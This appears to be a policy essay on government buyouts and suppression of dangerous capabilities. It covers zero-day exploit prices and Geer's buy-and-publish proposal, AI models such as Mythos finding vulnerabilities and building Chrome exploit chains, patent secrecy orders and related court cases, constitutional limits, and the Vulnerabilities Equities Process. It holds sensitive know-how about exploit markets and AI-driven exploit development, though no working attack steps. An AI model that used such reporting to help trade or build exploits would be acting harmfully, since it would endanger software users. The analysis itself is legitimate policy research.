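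| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any smartphone, by text message | $20 million |

These figures need some caution because they are the most a broker offers for a perfect product, and a new firm may advertise a huge sum mainly to get noticed. The exploits also differ, since an attack that needs no click is worth more than one that requires the victim to open a link, and a modern iPhone is much harder to break into than one from 2012. Still, the top price for an iPhone exploit rose 28-fold in twelve years if we compare only the Forbes and Crowdfense figures.

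Figures for agencies' spending are harder to find. The Washington Post reported in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had set aside $25.1 million that year for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. That would have bought about a hundred iPhone exploits at the top price on Greenberg's list, or three at Crowdfense's 2024 price.

Software makers also pay finders, but usually less. Apple doubled its top standard reward to $2 million in October 2025, with bonuses that can take the total above $5 million. Some finders may accept a few million dollars less to report to Apple, because they can talk about the work afterwards and don't have to wonder who will use the exploit. To buy from the others, an agency that wants to take exploits off the market has to outbid the brokers.

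### Geer's offer to outbid everyone

At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2014, Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy up vulnerabilities and publish them (Geer 2014, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*). In the version posted to the Dailydave mailing list, the government would tell any seller with another offer, "Show us a competing bid, and we'll give you 10x."

Geer reasoned that publication would destroy the value of other countries' stockpiles. If the United States bought and published a flaw that an adversary had been secretly holding, the software's maker would patch it and the adversary's exploit would stop working. The government wouldn't need to know which exploits its rivals had, as long as it bought and fixed nearly every flaw they could be using. Overpaying would also lead more people to look for flaws, which Geer counted as a benefit because each discovery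 would lead to a fix.

The plan depends on whether software flaws are sparse or dense, a question Geer took from Bruce Schneier. Fixing one exploitable flaw removes a sixth of the ways into a program that has six, but makes no measurable difference to a program that has six thousand. Geer thought the plan would eventually succeed if flaws were sparse "or even merely numerous". If they were dense, it would only raise costs for software makers and taxpayers.

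Schneier thought flaws were probably plentiful. If so, the flaws the United States finds will mostly differ from the ones China finds, and publishing the American collection will leave most of the Chinese one intact. Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* made the same objection to Geer's plan a few days after the speech, and added that Russian and Chinese finders would not sell to the United States.

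Geer had anticipated the second objection. He argued that because people were automating the search for flaws, a finder who refused to sell to the Americans would know that someone else could find the same flaw and sell it to them, and so would be desperate to sell before his exploit lost its value. But a finder in a hurry can sell quickly to his own government, and in China he may have little choice, so Geer's argument works better for finders who care only about money.

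The tenfold promise is also easy to abuse. A seller could ask a friend to make a false bid of $1 million and then collect $10 million from the government. Officials would need to check that the rival bidder was real and able to pay, which would be hard because genuine rival bidders are often foreign spies or anonymous brokers. A published price list would avoid this problem, but the government would overpay for some flaws and offer too little to attract others.

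The number of flaws may be the wrong thing to measure, though. Breaking into a modern browser or phone usually takes a chain of several flaws, such as one to run code inside the browser, one to escape its protective "sandbox", and one to take over the operating system. If there are ten usable flaws for the first step, ten for the second and two for the third, they combine into 200 possible chains, but fixing the two flaws in the last step breaks all 200. A government that could identify the scarce step could buy far fewer flaws than Geer proposed. It would probably have to pay a great deal for each, since other buyers would know they were scarce.

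### What AI did to supply in 2026

The evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary flaws are dense. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. In a ProPublica story republished by Techdirt, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke describe a Microsoft presentation according to which Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, the company's widely used collaboration software, in April alone, while managers admitted that engineers couldn't patch them as fast as the model found them. Many of these bugs would be of little use to an attacker on their own. But a government that tried to buy all of them at exploit prices would have run out of money long before it had bought every bug in SharePoint.

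AI has also made it easier to turn flaws into working attacks. In October the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build a Chrome exploit from three flaws in six days. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the exploit could run code on a Windows computer and values it at $250,000. Google has since fixed all three flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which kinds they find. Kovacs (2026), covering the same research, reports that flaws found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Buyers pay most for flaws of this kind.

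These changes could raise or lower prices. Cheaper discovery should lower prices by bringing in more sellers. Faster patching also lowers what a buyer will pay for each exploit. If an agency values a working exploit at $100,000 a month and the flaw has a 5% chance of being fixed each month, the exploit lasts 20 months on average and is worth about $2 million. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, it lasts five months and is worth $500,000. But if patching also removes most of the alternatives, agencies will compete for the few exploits that still work and may value each month far more highly. There isn't yet enough public evidence on actual sales in 2026 to know which effect is larger. The $250,000 figure for XBOW's chain is well below the $3 million that Crowdfense offered for Chrome exploits in 2024, but the two may not be comparable, since brokers reserve their top prices for exceptionally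 reliable and stealthy attacks.

In *Everything is about to “go dark”* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that major software is likely to "run out of remotely-exploitable bugs" over the next two years, because the number of useful bugs is limited and software makers can now use AI to search their own code continuously. He thinks this is excellent for everyone's security, but a nightmare for police and intelligence agencies. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) explains that agencies turned to hacking tools, which need unpatched flaws, because encryption kept them out of suspects' devices. Green worries that agencies without exploits will instead press companies to build in deliberate weaknesses, known as backdoors, which foreign spies could also find.

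In September, Schneier (2026) predicted more cautiously that the number of known vulnerabilities will keep rising as AI gets better at finding them, then fall as AI runs out of new ones to find. He doesn't claim to know when the fall will start or how steep it will be.

One reason for doubt is that companies are also using AI to write much more software, which brings new flaws. Green's argument is most convincing for the core of phone operating systems and browsers, where code changes fairly slowly and Apple and Google can afford to search constantly for flaws. Ordinary business software changes faster and often has weaker security teams. Microsoft's trouble with SharePoint suggests that even a very rich company can find flaws faster than it fixes them. Some flaws, like the one behind usbliter8, will last as long as the hardware.

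If Green is right, flaws in the most important software would finally be scarce enough for Geer's plan to work, but the plan would be less necessary because the makers' own AI systems would already be finding those flaws for the price of some computing time. The US government has tried something like a small, cheap version of the plan. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set aside $1.4 million for finalists in a competition to build AI systems that find and fix flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Even if DARPA paid out the whole sum, each flaw cost it less than $17,000. The agency could pay so little partly because the research teams wanted the flaws fixed anyway, so it didn't have to outbid a spyware company.

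### From buying exploits to buying models

A dangerous finding by an AI system can be sold much like an exploit. The finder can demonstrate it, a broker can vouch for it, and the contract can spread the payments over time. The main difference is who the finders are. XBOW can build a Chrome exploit with a model that anyone can rent, so many people without a record in the trade can soon offer something similar. An agency will have dealt with few of these sellers before and may never deal with them again, so it loses the repeat business that has made promises of exclusivity at least somewhat credible.

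A model that produces findings is worth far more than any one of them. If a model could produce a $250,000 exploit every six days, a year's output would be worth about $15 million at that price, and its owner could run many copies at once. This is only a rough indication, because the price would fall long before the owner sold them all, and because XBOW's own staff and tools contributed to its result. As another rough indication, the investment firm Thoma Bravo bought Magnet Forensics, which has more than 6,000 customers, for $1.3 billion in 2023. That is roughly 190 times Crowdfense's best price for an iPhone exploit.

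The most capable models also have very few possible sellers. An unreleased Anthropic model built five working exploit chains against major platforms in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra, which the company restricted in September, developed exploits in tests, including two for zero-day flaws. A government can easily identify companies like these, inspect them and take them to court. They also expect to deal with the government for many years, so a secret second sale would be much riskier for them than for an anonymous freelancer.

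The developers would know their bargaining power, however, and a promise from one of them wouldn't stop the others. A contract could partly solve this by adapting the instalment clause. The government would pay for each month the developer withheld its model, and stop paying once a rival released a model with the same capabilities. For Mythos, those payments would have lasted only weeks, until GPT-5.5 matched it. A developer that foresaw this would ask for most of the money in advance.

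## Ordering secrecy and paying for it: patent secrecy orders

An agency that buys exploits needs a willing seller, but under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 the US government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. The inventor can then claim compensation. This is the closest thing in American law to a compulsory buyout. About 6,500 of these secrecy orders are in force, and inventors have rarely collected compensation.

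### From patent application to secrecy order

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor has to publish how it works, so the Patent and Trademark Office sees many sensitive inventions before the public does. Its staff screen every application against a list of technologies that concern the defence agencies, such as explosives, navigation equipment and computers.

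Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner of Patents shows applications that look sensitive to the Defense Department and other designated agencies. If an agency's head believes publication would harm national security, the Commissioner has to issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The Commissioner can't overrule the agency or weigh the danger against the inventor's losses.

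According to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the mildest type of secrecy order mainly prevents illegal exports and leaves the inventor fairly free to use the technical details. A stricter type applies the ordinary rules for classified material, and a general order covers cases that fit neither.

An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it for as long as it believes the national interest requires it. In wartime or a declared national emergency, orders stay in force without yearly renewal. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950, and it had this effect on secrecy orders until 1979. In 1980 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives concluded that the system still ran "without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny".

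An inventor who knowingly breaks an order faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. The Commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the inventor loses the patent and any claim to compensation. American inventors cannot avoid an order by filing abroad first, because they need a licence to do that.

Inventors can petition the Patent Office to lift an order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. They can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, warns in *Your patent sucks* that they can't simply ask a court to lift the order. The Patent Office expects only about five requests a year to lift an order, and about twenty to change one or to get permission to tell someone about the invention.

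### How many inventions are secret

The number of orders in force fell during the 1990s and early 2000s, then began to rise. There were 5,002 in 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007), and 6,543 in fiscal 2025, according to Hansen. The table shows Patent Office figures from the Federation's *Invention Secrecy 2016* (2016), its later report on 2018, and its running tally, *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Private inventors here are people and companies who made the invention without government support.

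| Fiscal year | Orders in force | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Private share of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 49 | 40% |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 | 51% |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 0% |

From 2020 to 2024, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, or 11%. Hansen counts another 18 in 2025. The government therefore uses the Act mostly on inventions it helped pay for, and it usually has a contract with those inventors as well. The NSA, which took the lead on AI and cryptography in 2026, sponsored only two of the 674 orders.

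Agencies rarely lift secrecy orders. They lifted 81 in those five years, out of roughly 6,000 in force. They lifted 77 in 2018 alone, but when the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of those inventions had since been patented, the Patent Office had no record of one.

### Proving the loss

An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention, but only once the Patent Office finds that it would otherwise have granted the patent. The inventor applies first to the agency that asked for secrecy. If they can't agree on an amount, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair right away, and the inventor can sue for more.

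The inventor has to prove an actual loss. A business that sues over lost sales would normally call customers to testify that they wanted to buy. But a secrecy order forbids the inventor to tell customers what the invention is, so an inventor who obeys it may have no such witnesses.

In September 1969 James Constant, a radar engineer in California, applied for a patent on a way to identify freight cars, trucks and shipping containers by scanning coded labels with radar. The government imposed a secrecy order in May 1970, which surprised him because he knew it had already declassified the radar technique. He petitioned against the order within a week and waited almost eleven months for a refusal. After his lawyers appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, the government lifted the order in August 1971. He received his patent a year later.

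Constant sued in 1978. The government argued that he had no claim because the order had not delayed his patent. Judge Davis of the Court of Claims rejected this argument in 1980 and let Constant try to prove that the secrecy itself had harmed him. Constant asked for $165,523 in lost profits, $62,184 in business losses, and about $4,700 for lawyers and his own time fighting the order. He also wanted compensation for losing the chance to compete and for delays to his foreign patents.

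In *Constant v. United States*, the trial judge, Seto, awarded Constant nothing. Constant was the only witness. Two banks had refused him loans, but neither had mentioned the secrecy order. Several federal agencies had turned down his proposals even though the order allowed him to tell them everything. The American railroads' association did return his proposal because of the order, but Seto gave this little weight because the railroads were already installing a rival optical system and had labelled 92% of the freight cars in a July 1971 sample. Constant couldn't recover his legal costs either, because the Act doesn't provide for them.

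Constant's claim would probably have been weak under any rules, because the market he expected never developed. But a secrecy order tends to create some of the gaps in evidence that counted against him. He had not built or tested his system before the order ended, and it is hard to raise money for a machine without describing it to investors. He also could not produce letters in which companies said they would have bought the system if not for the order. Seto did point out that Constant could have asked for permission to talk to particular customers and never did.

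Later inventors have had similar trouble. In *Linick v. USA* (2012), an engineer told the Court of Federal Claims that secrecy orders had stopped him from marketing his technology. He lost because he could show neither actual damage nor a causal link. But when a husband and wife who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles sued in 2014, the government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before trial.

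Some inventors sue before their secrecy order is lifted. The physicist Otto Halpern applied for a patent in 1945 on a way to avoid detection by radar. *Halpern v. United States* recounts that the Patent Office approved 14 of his claims in 1951 but could not issue the patent, and that the military then refused to compensate him. The order was still in force when he sued in 1956. The government argued that he had to wait until it ended, but an appeals court disagreed in 1958 because a judge could hear the case in private.

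Claims are probably easier to prove when the government uses an invention, because purchases and deliveries leave records. Finnegan's *Honeywell Has Standing Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010) explains how an appeals court let Honeywell pursue such a claim. The lower court then had to determine whether the government's use resulted from the secret application. But a buyout is meant to keep a capability away from everyone else, and the government may never use it. The inventor then has to prove lost sales, which Constant and Linick failed to do.

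### What secrecy does to later inventions

The government used secrecy orders most during the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies orders on more than 11,000 patent applications from that period. An earlier version of the research, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, found that the orders fell most heavily on radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The Patent Office lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended. This timing is useful for research because it depended on the war and had little to do with each invention's merits.

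Gross found that firms that received secrecy orders shifted their patenting to other technical fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. In the affected technologies, secrecy also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, kept some newcomers from patenting at all, and limited commercial use.

The orders seem to have achieved their purpose, though, since Gross found that they kept sensitive technology out of public view. This is encouraging for withholding in general, but wartime conditions were unusually favourable. Many inventors wanted to help the war effort, and the military was the main customer for radar anyway. Keeping something out of public view is also easier than keeping it from foreign spies.

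De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) found similar harm under the 1951 Act in *Do patents enable disclosure?* They matched patents that had once been under a secrecy order with comparable patents that had not, and counted how often later patents cited each group. Inventions that stayed secret for five years received 45% fewer citations on average and did not catch up after the government released them. Researchers can study only the inventions that agencies have released, so nobody outside government knows how much harm the thousands of remaining orders have done.

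A buyout is meant to cause some of this loss. A government that suppresses a recipe for a pathogen wants nobody to build on it. But a model that finds software flaws also helps people fix them, and a long period of secrecy would hold back that work too.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

In 2026 the NSA asked AI companies to pause cryptography research, almost fifty years after a similar dispute with university researchers. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that a planned symposium on cryptography might break export law. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts that the society held the symposium, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would support them. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the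 agency had tried to suppress scholarly work.

That October the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, an associate professor there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order. The university protested, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

The second order of 1978 covered the Phasorphone, a device for scrambling voices on telephones and citizens' band radio. Carl Nicolai, William Raike and two partners had designed it to sell for about $100. Time reported that NSA officials first offered the inventors research contracts and, after they declined, consulting work. They declined that too, and then learned that the NSA had blocked their patent. A consultant to the NSA would probably have had to keep the work secret, so the offer may have amounted to a small buyout,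 with a secrecy order available if the inventors refused.

NSA staff disagreed about the order. Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history in which neither the research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting American communications wanted to classify the device. Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official, argued that it used well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign communications wanted secrecy and prevailed. The inventors went to the press, and the NSA dropped the order later that year.

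After these two defeats, Inman looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. A group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the author made the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed even voluntary restraints on research outside government.

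The rules the NSA drafted in 2026 could go much further than this, with security clearances and a first look at important findings. The agency is also in a stronger position, because the AI companies of 2026 have much more to lose by refusing than the people it faced in 1978. Those were four inventors who had little to lose from publicity and a professor whose university defended him.

### Atomic secrets and the compensation board

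Congress went further with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone writes it down, even if the author has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act also bars patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons and requires inventors to report them to the government.

Inventors who lose out can apply to a Patent Compensation Board. The government considers how useful, new and important the invention is and how much federal money went into it, and can also consider what it cost to develop. The inventor of a bomb component can therefore receive compensation without proving that a customer would have bought it.

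This approach would suit AI better than the one under which Constant lost. A developer could use its accounts to show what it spent training a model, even if it had never sold access to the model. But the cost of a capability can be a poor measure of its value. XBOW built a Chrome exploit in six days with a rented model, and a failed training run can cost as much as a successful one.

Mark and Scher consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. They also describe how nuclear secrecy began with scientists, who were neither ordered nor paid to keep their work secret. In 1940, physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

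Withholding a single paper may therefore have made a considerable difference, but partly because the Germans made a mistake. Nuclear weapons also need large, conspicuous factories, so a country that learns the science still has years of work ahead, whereas someone who obtains an exploit or model weights can use them almost at once.

### Why the patent law misses most AI capabilities

The Invention Secrecy Act would have been of little use in the AI cases of 2026, because it covers only what inventors put in patent applications. A company doesn't patent a list of flaws in someone else's software. It can protect its model weights and training methods as trade secrets as long as it takes reasonable care to hide them. A mathematical result, such as a faster way to attack a cipher, isn't patentable by itself.

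A secrecy order would also be slow and incomplete. Davida's order arrived six months after the patent application, whereas GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks. An order forbids the inventor to publish or disclose the invention, but a developer could keep running the model privately, where it could still be stolen or misused.

Congress could pass a wider law that covered unpatented findings and models. The Fifth Amendment would determine when the government had to pay, and the First Amendment would limit its power to impose silence even if it paid.

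### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Secret information can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered research data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to get permission to sell pesticides. The Court held that using or disclosing Monsanto's trade secrets could be a taking if the company had submitted them between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted later, because Monsanto knew by then that the agency might disclose the data and submitted it anyway.

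A developer that gives the government early access to an AI model under a promise of secrecy would have a fairly good claim if officials passed the model's weights to a rival. Congress could weaken the claim by warning developers in advance that the government might share what they submit. How far Congress could go is unclear, since a developer may have no practical way to sell a model without submitting it.

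The Supreme Court considered a program to keep goods off the market in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support the price of raisins, the government required growers to hand over part of their crop, which in one year came to 47%. Marvin and Laura Horne refused. The Court ruled that the government can't seize raisins without paying for them, just as it can't seize a house. It said a limit on how many raisins a grower may sell might cost the grower just as much, but wouldn't automatically be a taking.

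An order to hand over a model's weights and delete every other copy looks much like the raisin case, so the government would probably have to pay. An order not to sell access looks more like a limit on sales. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) the Court allowed an uncompensated ban on selling eagle feathers that traders already owned, partly because the traders could keep them. For such restrictions, judges generally consider the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. A developer that spent billions on a model before any rule existed could make a strong case on the first two points. The government would reply that it was protecting the public from a dangerous product.

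A demand for a copy is harder to classify, because the developer keeps the original. *Monsanto* suggests that the harm lies in losing exclusivity, so the government might not have to pay for a copy that stays in its vault.

These rules give the government an awkward incentive to ban sales of a dangerous model rather than take it, because it probably has to pay for a model it takes but may owe nothing for a ban. If Anthropic had sought compensation for the nineteen days in June, it might have received nothing, because the government never took its weights. It would at least have had better evidence than Constant, because Fable was already on sale and the company could have shown what it earned before the shutdown. The owner of an unreleased model would have no sales to use as evidence.

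A voluntary buyout would therefore often pay a developer more than the Constitution requires, though the government might accept this to get developers to come forward.

### When payment isn't enough

A secrecy order that is lawful as a taking because the government pays compensation could still be unlawful censorship. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2013* (2013) suggests that secrecy orders on private inventors may be particularly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge as prior restraints. At that time, nobody seemed to have brought such a challenge in court. The couple with the missile defence raised the issue in their 2014 lawsuit, but the case settled before a judge ruled on it.

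According to Mark and Scher, the government could classify AI research only by showing that publishing it poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional, and a general appeal to national security isn't enough to overcome that presumption.

A working attack on encryption that banks use today might meet this standard. A better training method that could contribute to a dangerous model a year later would be much less likely to meet it. Even the cryptographic findings of 2026 might not have met it, because Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

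In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge accepted that the danger was grave, but the order bound only the magazine. Other people then published much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could decide whether the order was constitutional.

Software also raises the question of whether code is speech. Mark and Scher draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and objected to needing a government licence to publish it. A district court agreed that his code was a form of expression. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law remains unsettled.

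Mark and Scher rely on this case to distinguish algorithms from weights. Engineers write, read and teach training algorithms, but nobody discusses ideas by exchanging the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Mark and Scher also say that courts may protect a company's research less strongly than a university's, so a professor who found a weakness in encryption might have a stronger right to publish it than an Anthropic employee who found the same one.

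They are more optimistic about requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model, though they worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. Courts treat such licensing as an administrative restraint and can accept it if the procedure protects the applicant well enough. Congress would have to authorise the scheme.

To convict someone of revealing a secret, prosecutors may have to confirm or disclose more of it. Mark and Scher note that officials often deal with leaks privately for this reason. The same problem would arise if the government tried to convince a judge that an unpublished attack on encryption was dangerous. The judge could hear the evidence in private, as in Halpern's case, but even then, more people would learn about the attack.

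## Deciding what to keep secret and what to disclose

A government that acquires a dangerous capability, by purchase or by order, still has to decide whether to use it, withhold it or disclose it. For software flaws, the US government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which federal agencies weigh the value of exploiting a secret flaw against the safety gained by telling the software's maker. No comparable procedure for AI capabilities is public, so anyone designing one would probably start from the VEP.

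### How the VEP works

The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in an encryption library that many websites use, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. Intelligence officials denied this, and revealed the VEP to show that the government would have disclosed such a flaw. But agencies had at first largely ignored the process. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, recalls that the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about without properly involving the National Security Council.

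The current U.S. rules date from November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack, which spread using EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the NSA. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Agencies are supposed to disclose them unless the government has an overriding interest in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

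An agency that learns of such a flaw sends a description to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to respond. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. Its members include the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command, which all use flaws to break into foreign systems. They also include departments with more reason to want flaws fixed, such as Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

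If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year until someone discloses or fixes the flaw. It must reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

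The charter lists questions for the board to consider. Some are about defence, such as how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. Others are about what agencies could learn by exploiting the flaw and whether they could learn it some other way. The board also considers relations with industry and other countries. It has no formula for combining the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws, because it can't tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain its code. She doubts the government can do better.

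### Why purchased flaws can escape review

An agency doesn't have to put a flaw through the VEP if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. The agency only has to report the flaw to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many flaws each agency has excluded. Amy Gaudion, in *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, notes that scholars, journalists and former officials have warned of loopholes in the VEP since it began.

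This gap in the VEP matters most for a buyout policy because every buyout begins with a contract. The agency that wants the flaw negotiates the contract, and it can prevent the rest of the government from weighing the public's interest by agreeing to a non-disclosure clause. According to Zero Day, a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when he plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. A seller who has promised exclusivity needs one less, but he may still want secrecy if his payments stop when the maker fixes the flaw. An agency that would rather use the flaw than disclose it has little reason to object to the clause.

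An agency can also buy the use of a flaw without learning what it is. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Jason Healey argues in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw. The FBI answered that it hadn't bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review. An agency that pays an AI developer to run a restricted model on its behalf could give the same answer, since it would see the results without knowing how the model got them.

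Congress could close this gap by forbidding agencies to sign away the right to disclose what they buy, and by requiring a review before they pay. Sellers who wanted to resell a flaw would charge more or refuse. This would be a small loss for a buyout, because a seller who intends to supply other customers can't offer the exclusivity the government wants.

### The public figures

The government has published almost no data on the VEP. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were going through the process for the first time, and agencies had kept the other ten secret in at least one earlier year. The intelligence agencies don't collect data on how many of the 39 the makers then fixed. The law requires a public appendix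 every year, going back to 2018, but the intelligence office had released only this one when Zero Day reported on it, and no later one seems to be public.

Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The new figures neither confirm nor contradict this, because they leave out how many flaws the government kept. The 29 new disclosures would be 90% of the new flaws if agencies kept about three, but only 22% if they kept 100. Even if we knew how many flaws agencies kept in one year, we couldn't work out the size of the stockpile, which also depends on how many older flaws still work and how many purchases skipped the review. The disclosure rate also treats all flaws equally, so an agency could disclose 90 minor bugs, keep ten that give access to most of the world's phones, and report a rate of 90%.

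It would help to know why the board changed its mind about the ten older flaws. If foreign spies had started to exploit them, the earlier decisions had left Americans exposed. If the flaws had merely stopped being useful to the NSA, the agency lost nothing by disclosing them, and their disclosure is little evidence of how much the board values defence.

The lack of a figure for how many flaws were fixed would be an even bigger problem for a buyout programme. Without that figure, an agency that bought flaws to get them repaired could not tell Congress whether it had achieved anything.

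### Why countries stockpile flaws

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models the decision as a game between two rival countries whose computers run the same software. A country that finds a flaw can disclose it or stockpile it. If it discloses the flaw, the maker fixes it at once and both countries score 0. If it stockpiles a flaw that its rival doesn't know about, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both countries stockpile the flaw, their advantages cancel out. Whether one country stockpiles it or both do, each also loses δ, a number between 0 and 1, because criminals can exploit the unfixed flaw. A country that finds a flaw doesn't know whether its rival found it earlier.

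Suppose the countries are equally skilled, so each has an even chance of finding the flaw first, and the other then has an even chance of finding it later. If δ is 0.2, the average scores are as follows, with country A's first.

| | B discloses | B stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| **A stockpiles** | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

A and B each score higher by stockpiling, whatever the other does. So both stockpile and lose 0.2, although both would have scored 0 if they had disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When δ rises above one third, at least one country does better by disclosing, and Moore and colleagues find that this is usually the less skilled one. But it is stable for both to disclose only if δ reaches 1, because a country that expects its rival to disclose everything takes no risk by stockpiling.

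The outcome also depends on r, the chance that the rival finds the same flaw. The model implies that two evenly matched countries will both stockpile as long as δ is below (1 − r)/(1 + r). If r is 10%, close to the rate that Moore and colleagues took from data on Windows flaws, this limit is 0.82, so both countries will tolerate a lot of crime to keep their stockpiles. The limit falls to 0.33 if r is 50% and to 0.05 if r is 90%. AI that leads rival countries to the same flaws would therefore strengthen the case for disclosure.

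Moore and colleagues also built a version in which countries use the flaws they find to attack. If both find the same flaw, whoever strikes first gains 1 and the other loses 1. A country that is more likely to strike first always prefers to keep the flaw secret, however unskilled it is. Both versions assume that there are only two countries, attacks always succeed, and fixes arrive instantly. But users can take months to install a fix, which makes disclosure somewhat less attractive than it is in the model.

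When two countries have stockpiled the same flaw, both would gain by disclosing it, but neither can ask about it without revealing that it has it. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a way to find these overlaps. Each country describes its exploits in a standard form that a computer can compare. A cryptographic method called multi-party computation then looks for matches without revealing the rest of either list. The countries could then disclose the flaws they share and keep the others secret. This depends on both countries describing the same flaw in the same way, and it is hard to see how they could do that for an AI model's general hacking skill.

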